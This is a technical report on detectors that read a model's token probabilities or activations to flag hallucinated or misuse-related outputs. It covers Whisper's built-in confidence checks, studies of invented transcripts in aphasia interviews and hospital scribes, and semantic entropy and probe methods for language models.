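# Lessons from deploying internal-signal detectors for model failures in production systems

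## What internal-signal detectors read, and how they are judged

An internal-signal detector estimates whether an AI model's output is likely to be wrong or harmful, using values the model computes while producing that output. These values may be the probability the model gave to each word, or the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. When the estimate crosses a set level, the detector flags the output, and the service's operator can block it, pass it to a person or just record it.

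Operators mostly want such detectors to catch hallucination and misuse. Hallucination is output that states something false as fact or has no basis in the input. Misuse is when a user tries to get help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Similar methods work for both, but companies have published much more about misuse detectors on live traffic than about hallucination detectors.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the text so far passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer computes a vector of thousands of numbers for each token, called the token's activation (or hidden state) at that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. By the time a word reaches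 the user, the model has already computed a probability for it and activations at every layer. Speech-transcription models such as OpenAI's Whisper also write token by token and produce the same signals.

### Output confidence

The simplest signal is the probability the model gave to each token it produced. Services usually report this as a log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their logarithms are zero or negative. A value closer to zero means a more confident model (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a Google guide for developers).

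Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge with "It opened in 1931", and each word is one token:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| opened | 0.85 | −0.163 |
| in | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| 1931 | 0.40 | −0.916 |

The four log-probabilities add up to −1.235, which corresponds to a probability of 0.29 for the whole sentence. Their mean is −0.309, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.73 per token. Perplexity, another common score, is the reciprocal of that per-token probability, or about 1.36. Detectors commonly use the mean because extra tokens can only lower the sum, which makes long answers look worse than short ones.

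The mean also has a defect, because high-probability tokens can hide an uncertain one. In the example, the uncertain token is the year, and three easy words already hide most of that uncertainty. Adding sixteen more tokens with probability 0.95 each would raise the mean to −0.10, although the probability of the year would be unchanged.

The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability is split among these phrasings, so a low figure for any one of them does not necessarily indicate doubt about the fact. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely the probability spreads over the groups. This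 takes several generations per question, which gives up most of the savings in compute.

A very high probability does not guarantee that a model's answer is correct. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a worked example for developers, a model read a short article on Ada Lovelace and judged whether it contained enough information to answer certain questions. The article only partly covered two of the questions, yet the model answered "False" to one with 99.14% probability and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI concludes that these probabilities measure the model's certainty and do not show whether its judgement is right.

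An operator can take a model's confidence figures at face value if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Models fresh from pre-training, where they learn only to predict the next token of a large body of text, tend to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is because pre-training tends to make easy improvements. A model that was 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time could reduce its training error just by lowering its confidence.

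Deployed models, however, have usually been trained further to follow instructions and to score well with human raters, which tends to damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets, measuring confidence by how often repeated samples agreed in meaning. Pre-trained models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, but instruction-tuned models and models that reasoned step by step before answering were not. One likely cause, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that the scoring models used in this further training often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

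A badly calibrated score can still be useful if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. An operator can then use data to find a workable cut-off, without treating the score as a literal probability.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as "this name is fabricated", from a model's activations. The idea goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached simple classifiers to the intermediate layers of neural networks and found that categories became easier to separate in deeper layers. Azaria and Mitchell later used probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and the probes were more accurate than output probabilities, according to the history in *Detection Without Correction* (2026).

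The standard linear probe computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1.

This example uses activations with two entries, though real ones have thousands. If the first token has h = (2, −1), and the detector has w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −1, then w·h = 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1. Adding b gives 1.1, and sigmoid(1.1) is 0.75. A second token with h = (0.5, 1) gives 0.4 − 0.5 − 1 = −1.1, and a score of 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags only the first token.

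The hard part is finding good values for w and b, which requires labelled examples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had open-weight models write long, detailed answers, and had a stronger model with web search mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. They trained the probes for their two main models on about 25,000 labelled samples, some of them short trivia answers.

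Designers also have to choose where to look:

- **Position.** *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection from the prompt alone, before the model has written any of the answer, from detection after the model has processed the whole answer.
- **Layer.** Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got the best results about three quarters of the way up an OpenAI model. Obeso and colleagues read a layer at 95% of the depth.
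- **Combining tokens.** Obeso and colleagues score a name or date by its highest-scoring token, which avoids the dilution that afflicts a mean. The misuse probes of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, go the other way. In training they average over 16 consecutive tokens, because a single stray spike could otherwise condemn a harmless conversation.

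### External checks, and the case for looking inside

The main alternative to an internal-signal detector is an external check, which examines only the model's text. A thorough check compares the finished text with sources. Obeso and colleagues describe two such systems, SAFE and FActScore, which break an answer into individual claims, search for evidence on each, and judge each claim against the results. One sentence can yield tens of claims, and each claim can need several searches and model calls. A lighter check uses a second language model to judge the text without searching. Even this is expensive at scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on misuse, notes that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

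Reading internal signals takes much less computation than running a separate model, because the monitored model has already done most of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that a hallucination probe takes 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the text takes 4.33 seconds, so the probe adds less than 0.2% to the running time.

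Internal signals are also useful because they exist before the output is complete, so a detector can stop a reply partway through. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside the software that serves live requests. Generation waits for an inline probe, which can abort the request before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation without delaying it, but can only record what it detects. Even an inline probe can be slightly late. In vLLM, a common serving engine, at least one extra token usually gets through because the engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests.

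The description "almost free" leaves out training data, engineering work and access to activations. Tillman and Mossing observe that a probe may need a lot of labelled training data, whereas an operator can simply ask a second model to do the monitoring. Khatri explains that research tools for reading activations handle one experiment at a time, while a serving engine mixes tokens from many users' requests into each pass and changes the mixture at every step, so the software must keep track of which activations belong to which request. Customers of a commercial model can sometimes request log-probabilities, but activations normally stay with whoever runs the model. A customer can instead use a sidecar model, a smaller, separate model that reads the same text so that its activations can feed a probe, but this means running that model too.

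The more basic limitation is that internal signals contain no outside evidence. If a model learned a false date in training and repeats it, its probabilities and activations may look just as they would for a true date, whereas a search could expose the error. Internal-signal detectors and external checks are therefore better treated as complementary. For harmful content, *Activation Monitoring* found that the mistakes of probes were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers, which suggests that each can catch some of what the other misses.

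### Measures of performance

A detector produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score raises a flag. (For log-probabilities, a low value raises the flag instead.) Suppose a detector checks 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and flags 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the correct ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all answers that are failures | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
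| Recall | Share of failures that the detector flags | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| False positive rate | Share of correct answers that the detector flags | 90 of 900, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are real failures | 70 of 160, or 44% |
| Flag rate | Share of all answers that the detector flags | 160 of 1,000, or 16% |

These figures are realistic. The best probes of Obeso and colleagues reached about 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate on long answers, with each name or date scored separately. For whoever reads the flags, precision matters most, and it falls steeply as failures become rarer, even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

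Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures, and lowering it does the opposite. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Google's *ROC and AUC* interprets it as the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example (here, a failure) above a random negative one. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration.

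Papers most often lead with AUROC, but it can mislead an operator, who has to run the detector at one threshold and can usually tolerate only a low false positive rate. For example, Obeso and colleagues found that token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) and semantic entropy had practically the same AUROC, 0.71, on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. At a 10% false positive rate, however, token entropy caught 30% of the fabricated items and semantic entropy caught 39%.

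Errors in the labels also make all of these measures less accurate, because a probe that correctly disagrees with a label is counted as wrong. When Obeso and colleagues tested their automatic labeller on text with 904 planted errors, it found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items as unsupported.

### Three grades of evidence

How much a detector's performance figure is worth depends on how it was measured. In an offline test, researchers run the detector on a fixed set of labelled examples. In a shadow deployment, the operator runs it on live traffic and records its flags without acting on them. In live use, people act on the flags, and the results include what those people do.

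Medical researchers have thought about this sequence more than those in most fields, and they often call the middle stage a silent trial. For example, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's National Health Service that first ran on real scans with its outputs hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, warns that offline results can substantially overestimate reliability because clinics bring time pressure, missing information and uneven data. A silent trial exposes those problems, along with delays and technical faults. However, *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that it cannot directly show whether the tool saves anyone work.

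Offline tests are by far the most common way to evaluate internal-signal detectors. The hallucination results of Obeso and colleagues and of Tillman and Mossing all come from offline tests, and Obeso and colleagues say their probes are not reliable enough for production use.

Public reports of shadow deployments are much rarer, and the clearest one concerns misuse. Cunningham and colleagues ran their detector on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 and measured a flag rate of 0.05%. A run like this measures how often the detector would flag traffic, but calculating recall also requires finding the harmful requests it missed. The evidence that the system catches attacks came from a separate exercise in which testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to break it. Google has put misuse probes for Gemini into live service, but the error rates that Kramár and colleagues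 published come from offline data sets.

Evidence on what people do with the flags is the scarcest, and it is limited even in medicine, which started earlier. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found that even silent trials had received less attention than the development before them or the formal clinical evaluation after them. Adelaide University's announcement of that review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), reported huge variation in how hospitals and researchers run such trials. For routine use, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers recommending clear ownership, reporting structures and feedback channels, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire a model.

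## Speech transcription: Whisper's built-in confidence checks

Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, includes a failure detector that is on by default. For each segment of audio, the software compares three scores with fixed thresholds, then keeps the text, transcribes the audio again or discards the text. OpenAI published the model and the code, so outsiders can test these checks, which they can rarely do with detectors inside commercial services.

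Whisper is also widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counted about 4.6 million downloads a month for the large-v3 version, against 568,000 for its nearest open rival. The model is accurate on ordinary speech, but it often writes sentences that nobody said when the audio contains only silence, music or background noise.

### How the checks work

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a model trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts. The model takes audio in 30-second segments. Its encoder turns the sound into activations, and its decoder writes the text much like a language model, with the audio as an extra input. OpenAI trained the model to produce a special no-speech token when a segment contains no speech. The probability the model gives to this token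 is called the no-speech probability.

| Check | Threshold | Failure it targets | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Below −1 | Text the model was unsure of | Transcribe again |
| Compression ratio | Above 2.4 | The same words over and over | Transcribe again |
| No-speech probability and mean log-probability together | Above 0.6 and below −1 | Text written over silence | Discard the text |

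Whisper decodes a segment again if it fails either of the first two checks. The first attempt uses temperature 0, which always favours the most probable tokens. After each failure, the software raises the temperature by 0.2, up to 1.0, which lets in some less likely tokens. This added randomness can help the model recover from a bad start. A mean log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 per token, so the first check catches only text in which the model had quite low confidence.

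The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after compression with gzip. Repeated phrases compress much more than ordinary sentences. For example, "Thank you." written twenty times has a ratio above 5. The ratio is not strictly an internal signal, since anyone with the transcript could compute it.

The third check is the silence rule. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone could not reliably identify silence, so they combined it with the log-probability confidence score. This protects real speech, because the software keeps words with a high enough confidence score even when the no-speech probability is high. Under a later correction to the code, OpenAI's *Bugfix*, a segment counts as silence only if it has failed the log-probability check. Failing the compression check is not enough.

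Radford and colleagues tested these measures on seven sets of long recordings, adding one at a time. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, was 11.0% with the simplest decoding. It fell to 10.6% with beam search, which follows several candidate transcripts at once. Adding the retry rule left the figures unchanged on all seven sets, although Radford and colleagues write that each measure reduces the error rate. Adding the silence rule then lowered the average to 10.2%.

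An occasional made-up sentence also barely changes an average like this, because it adds few errors to an hour of speech. Radford and colleagues acknowledged "complete hallucination" as a remaining problem and described the checks as a workaround.

Whether a deployed copy of Whisper runs the checks depends on the software around it. Cloudflare's hosted version, *whisper large v3 turbo*, keeps OpenAI's default thresholds of 0.6, 2.4 and −1. The serving engine vLLM offers none of the three thresholds, as Zolkepli points out, so a company that moves Whisper to vLLM loses the checks without changing the model. OpenAI provides token log-probabilities on request for some of its newer speech models, according to its developer reference page *Create transcription*, but customers have to build their own check from them.

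### A silent clip, step by step

Suppose a recording contains ten seconds of an empty room. The model gives the no-speech token a probability of 0.30, then writes "Thank you for watching." The figures here are made up for illustration:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| you | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| for | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| watching | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| . | 0.80 | −0.223 |

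The mean log-probability is −0.29, well above −1, so the first check passes. The phrase is short and repeats nothing, so gzip cannot shrink it and the second check passes too. Whisper therefore does not retry. The silence rule applies only when the no-speech probability is above 0.6, and here it is 0.30, so Whisper adds the sentence to the transcript.

Even a better no-speech estimate of 0.95 would not have made the software discard the text, because the rule also requires low confidence and the model's confidence was high. This requirement protects real speech from being discarded, but it also protects fluent text that the model invented.

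For comparison, the opening sentence of a Whisper transcript of a spoken film clip at the Internet Archive has a mean log-probability of −0.17, a compression ratio of 1.50 and a no-speech probability of 0.08. The invented phrase in the example seems to have only slightly lower confidence.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in the real model, where invented text often has high confidence and an unexpectedly low no-speech probability. They trace it to training transcripts that were collected from the internet and not checked by hand. Some of these paired silence or music with unrelated text, such as a video's closing thanks, and the model learned the association. Confidence then measures how familiar the phrase is in that setting, which has little to do with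 whether anyone said it.

### Tests on audio without speech

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) at AGH University of Krakow ran the largest test, reported in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They assembled 301,317 clips of sound effects, noise and silence, leaving out anything tagged as speech, human voices, singing or music, so any words in the transcripts had to be invented. Large-v3 produced words for 121,378 clips (40.3%). "Thank you" made up 25% of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another 10%. In a smaller experiment with 200 sounds cut or extended to different lengths, the rate of invented text was 52% at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty.

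Barański and colleagues did not test the whole detector. They fixed the temperature at 0 to make the results repeatable, which ruled out retries. The silence rule presumably stayed on, since they left most other settings at their defaults. Retries might have removed some of the invented text, but they start only when text is repetitive or low-confidence, and loops made up just 9% of the total. Even when a retry starts, it only produces another transcript of a clip that has nothing to transcribe.

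Aparin and colleagues tested the silence rule more directly, again at temperature 0, by running 26,963 non-speech clips through two versions of Whisper. The rule accepted 73% of the clips as speech with the small model and 87% with large-v3.

Part of the gap between 40% and 87% comes from the choice of audio, and part from what each group counted. On 42 clips of room tone, Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words on 62% but wrote something, if only a full stop, on all of them. The source of the audio made an even larger difference. Using automatic checks for invented text, Zolkepli found failures in 55% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of unedited YouTube sound, and in 0.4% of clips from a podcast and YouTube collection that its makers had already cut down to speech. An operator therefore cannot apply any of these rates to its own audio without knowing how much of that audio is empty.

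Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found that lowering the no-speech threshold made little difference on three sets of environmental sounds. They discarded text whenever the no-speech probability passed the threshold, regardless of the model's confidence in the text. At the default of 0.6, large-v3 still wrote text on 44%, 76% and 21% of the clips in the three sets, an average of 47%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced the average only to 46%.

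Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 worked better for the medium-sized model. It cut the model's average from 29% to 13%, while the share of real speech wrongly rejected rose from 0.1% to 0.8%. That speech came from audiobooks, which are unusually clear, so more speech could be wrongly rejected in other recordings. A threshold that works well for one version of Whisper may be nearly useless for another.

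### Tests on real speech

Hallucinations are easy to count in silent recordings because any transcribed words are invented. But most recordings contain speech, where the detector has to distinguish invented phrases from misheard ones. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of company earnings calls. Human annotators had marked hallucinations in 858 of 3,611 large-v3 transcripts (24%), counting even single invented words.

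The group trained a simple classifier on Whisper's three built-in scores. It reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 23.6%. Flagging every transcript would have done better, with an F1 of about 38% at the data set's overall hallucination rate. The published accuracy figures imply a rate nearer 15% in the held-out test data, but flagging everything would still score about 26% there.

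This result is slightly weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because F1 depends on the classifier's threshold as well as on the quality of the signals. Jasiński and colleagues don't report AUROC for the three scores, which would measure signal quality separately from the threshold. Still, their explanation is plausible. Low confidence is also common when the model mistranscribes speech because the audio is poor, so it doesn't distinguish invented text from ordinary errors.

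The decoder's activations contain much more information. The group first trained a linear probe on each of the decoder's 32 layers. The best probe, at layer 15, reached an AUROC of 0.82, and the middle layers did better than the early and late ones. Averaging over all the tokens worked better than taking the highest value, which suggests that invented text shifts the activations throughout a passage rather than in a single spike.

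They then trained a larger detector, a small neural network that reads the whole sequence of activations in both directions. On the held-back test data it caught 67% of the hallucinations, and 58% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 62.1%. (A higher figure in the paper, 65.5%, comes from cross-validation on the training data.)

Other methods came close only when given a correct human transcript to compare against, which an operator does not have. Without that transcript, the score of a classifier using features of the text fell from 62.8% to 37.7%, and that of a prompted language model fell from 58.7% to 32.8%.

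So the built-in checks perform poorly partly because they reduce the model's computation to two or three numbers, and a trained probe can recover some of the information they discard. The probe is still far from reliable. It missed a third of the hallucinations, and about four in ten of its flags were wrong. All of the methods did poorly on short hallucinations, and every detector missed the same 12% of hallucinations in the test, nearly all of them single words such as "was" or "the". The probe did better on longer audio, catching 75% of hallucinations in clips longer than eight seconds.

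Aparin and colleagues used activations to prevent invented text instead of flagging it. While the model ran, they pushed the encoder's activations away from a pattern associated with invented text. The share of non-speech clips that Whisper large-v3 treated as speech fell from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

### Removing silence before transcription

A simpler approach is to remove silence before the audio reaches Whisper. A voice activity detector, a small separate model, identifies the parts of a recording that contain speech, and the software passes only those parts to Whisper. This is an external check in the sense of the previous section, because it doesn't use Whisper's internal computation.

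Barański and colleagues compared this with Whisper's own settings. They took 80 short speech recordings that Whisper transcribed perfectly and added noises before them, after them or both. They then counted transcripts that contained loops or phrases from a list of common inventions:

| Method | Transcripts with detected inventions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.3% | 104.8% |
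| Whisper's setting for skipping long silences | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| Deleting loops and listed phrases afterwards | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, a voice activity detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Silero and deletion together | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The error rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors. The zero for deletion is true by definition, since the count used the same list of phrases, so the error rates are the fairer comparison. Silero had clearly lower error rates than everything Whisper offered. In a related experiment, beam search, which OpenAI recommended to reduce looping, raised the share of results containing detected inventions from 20% with one candidate transcript to 28% with five.

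Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also found a large benefit from putting a voice activity detector in front of Whisper. That version produced text for 5% of their non-speech clips on average, compared with 47% for the ordinary model, and it rejected none of the audiobook speech.

Removing silence before transcription can also remove whispered speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that makes dictation software, had one person dictate messages in a normal voice and in a whisper. When Whisper received all of the audio, its word error rate on the 16 whispered messages was 10%. When Silero removed what it classed as silence, the rate rose to 51%, mostly because 45% of the words were missing. On 107 other speakers, the rate for whispered speech rose from 12% to 38%. Normal speech in a quiet room lost nothing, so a test on ordinary recordings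 would not have revealed the problem.

Silero classed only 37% of the whispered audio as speech, and making it much more sensitive did not help much, as the error rate was still 41%. Another filter, TEN, classed 79% of the same audio as speech and kept the error rate at 11%. TEN let through somewhat more silence than Silero, and Whisper produced text for two of ten empty clips with TEN, none with Silero and six with no filter. TEN was also more likely to class background talk as speech. Operators therefore need to test a filter on quiet and unusual voices as well as on silence.

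Training Whisper to output nothing when there is no speech involves the same trade-off. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of the model whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It output words on 9% of non-speech clips, but it recovered 41% of the test phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 70% for the base model. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on non-speech audio and synthetic speech clips of "thank you for watching" and similar phrases. The best version output words on 2% of the room-tone clips and recovered 83% of the test phrases, which were also synthetic speech. But it still output words on 48% of real voice-free recordings on which an earlier model had failed.

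### Inventions in interviews with people with aphasia

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of the harm. It used recorded interviews, some of them with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers took 13,140 short segments of English speech from a research archive and ran them through OpenAI's hosted Whisper in April and May 2023, at its default settings. Their method relied on invented text changing from one run to the next. A program picked out segments where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, and the researchers then checked these by hand.

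The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some segments failed in both runs, so there were 312 faulty transcripts. The figure of "187 hallucinations" in press reports refers to the number of segments. The true figure is probably higher, because the method would miss invented text that was the same in both runs.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the comparison group, probably because people with aphasia pause more. On average, 41% of their audio contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others. Longer silences were associated with more inventions even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The difference between the groups is modest, but average accuracy understates the risk for people whose speech is slow or halting.

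Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the faulty transcripts harmful. Some contained violence, and others included made-up names, relationships or health conditions. In one, a speaker describes a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper adds that he killed a number of people.

In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced invented text. The drop is too large to be chance, since about 83% of the original runs on these segments had failed. The researchers credit an update from the previous month that made Whisper skip silent periods. The improvement therefore probably came from handling silence differently, with no change to the confidence thresholds.

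### Hospital transcription

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that hospitals were using Whisper-based tools to transcribe consultations, although OpenAI had warned against using the model in high-risk settings (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). Schellmann was also an author of the aphasia study. The report focused on Nabla, whose tool more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. The report does not document a case of invented text harming a patient, and such cases are hard to find because consultations are confidential.

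Nabla's tool erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so transcripts could not be checked against it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own model, starting from Whisper, on 7,000 hours of medical recordings that it had annotated by hand. A second system then wrote a note for the patient's record from the transcript, split the note into individual facts, and used a language model to check each one against the transcript and the patient's details.

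This last step can catch facts that the note-writing system made up. It is much less likely to catch those the speech model made up, because the invented sentence in the transcript would support the false fact in the note. The remaining safeguard is the clinician, who reviews the note soon after the visit and may remember that nobody mentioned that fact.

Two days later Nabla (2024) reported that its model had produced no hallucinations on the 187 segments from the aphasia study. Reviewers had compared the output with the correct transcripts in three passes. The result is useful evidence that Nabla's model did not share those failures, but weak evidence of how often it invents text in general. Koenecke and colleagues had picked the segments because Whisper failed on them, so a model with different weaknesses would probably do well. Five competing speech services also had no comparable failures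 on the segments, and OpenAI's own service failed on only 12 by the end of 2023. A stronger test would use a new sample of medical conversations, with plenty of pauses, and score every transcript against the audio.

Most clinicians using the tool could not have checked a transcript against the audio for their own patients. Nabla confirmed that it did not store recordings by default, saying this would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. A clinician could keep the audio of a particular visit if the employer's policy allowed it and the patient agreed. Nabla instead monitored errors through clinicians' edits and complaints, which reveal only the errors that clinicians notice. It said that hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue".

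Such tools, now usually called AI scribes, have since become more common. They generally write a summary as well as a transcript, and the summary can introduce errors of its own. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), from the London company Tortus AI, proposes a way to measure errors in these summaries.

Official scrutiny of AI scribes has lagged behind their use. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, had found scribes making these errors. The National Health Service was using 27 of these tools, and none was regulated as a medical device. A wrong drug name is a different failure from a sentence invented over silence, but a clinician needs the recording to settle either one. Keeping recordings has its own risks. In *Before AI scribes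 become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, Lewis (2026) called for rules on patient privacy and on who controls the audio before health systems require clinicians to use scribes.

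## Detecting false statements in language-model text

A language model's answer often can't be checked against a reference the way a transcript can be checked against a recording. When a chatbot gives a date without looking it up, nothing in the conversation shows whether the date is right. Researchers have tried to predict these errors from the model's own computation, using token probabilities, semantic entropy and probes on hidden states. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need.

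### Token probabilities

Some detectors use the least probable token instead of the mean log-probability, which can hide a single doubtful word. *HALT* (2026) treats the log-probabilities as a time series, so its detector can also use the order of confident and doubtful tokens.

Scores based on token probabilities work much better on short answers than on long ones. When Obeso and colleagues tested perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.90 for one-fact trivia answers but 0.76 for the names and dates in long answers. With Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0.81 and 0.71. This is probably because a trivia answer contains little besides the fact itself, while a long answer can be worded in many ways and several details could come next. A token in a long answer may therefore have a low probability for reasons unrelated to whether a fact is doubtful.

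The trivia figures also somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers asked each question five times and kept only those the model got right every time or wrong every time, which removed the borderline cases.

### Semantic entropy

To group sampled answers by meaning, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers together if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller, specialised model judges the implications. The score is the entropy of the groups:

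H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings found. The simplest version estimates p(c) as the share of sampled answers with that meaning.

Suppose a model answers "When did the bridge open?" five times:

| Sampled answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1931 | Opened in 1931 |
| It opened in 1931 | Opened in 1931 |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | Opened in 1931 |
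| 1932 | Opened in 1932 |
| It opened in 1929 | Opened in 1929 |

The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so H = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five different years would give 1.61, the maximum for five samples. Entropy over the exact wordings would also be 1.61 here, because no two answers match word for word, even though three of the five agree in meaning.

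Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, using ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state.

The version based on shares needs only the text of the answers, so a customer can run it on a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden. This version is strictly an external check, although it estimates a property of the model's distribution.

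Grouping answers by meaning can fail when the answers differ in detail. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software treated these as different meanings and reported a likely error, although the answers agreed.

Long answers are harder to check because they contain many facts, and a new sample may mention different ones. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the entropies. Obeso and colleagues instead stopped the text just before each name or date, sampled ten continuations and grouped them. With this method, an answer with 30 names and dates would need 300 continuations, plus the comparisons between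 them.

Later tests have been less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 data sets. On question answering, semantic entropy averaged 0.59 to 0.66 depending on the model, and plain perplexity beat it on all four models. Li, Fang and colleagues took five samples where Farquhar and colleagues took ten, which may explain part of the difference. In *HalluScan* (2026), another offline benchmark, semantic entropy was the best method tested, but its AUROC was only 0.688.

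A variant that uses less compute avoids sampling at detection time. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. Training needs no truth labels because the target is computed from sampled answers. The results depend heavily on the model. In *OpenHalDet*, the probes averaged 0.81 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

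### Confident errors

Semantic entropy, like token probability, can indicate low uncertainty about a false answer. If most of the training text gives the wrong year for the bridge, the model will probably repeat that year in all five samples, and the entropy will be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

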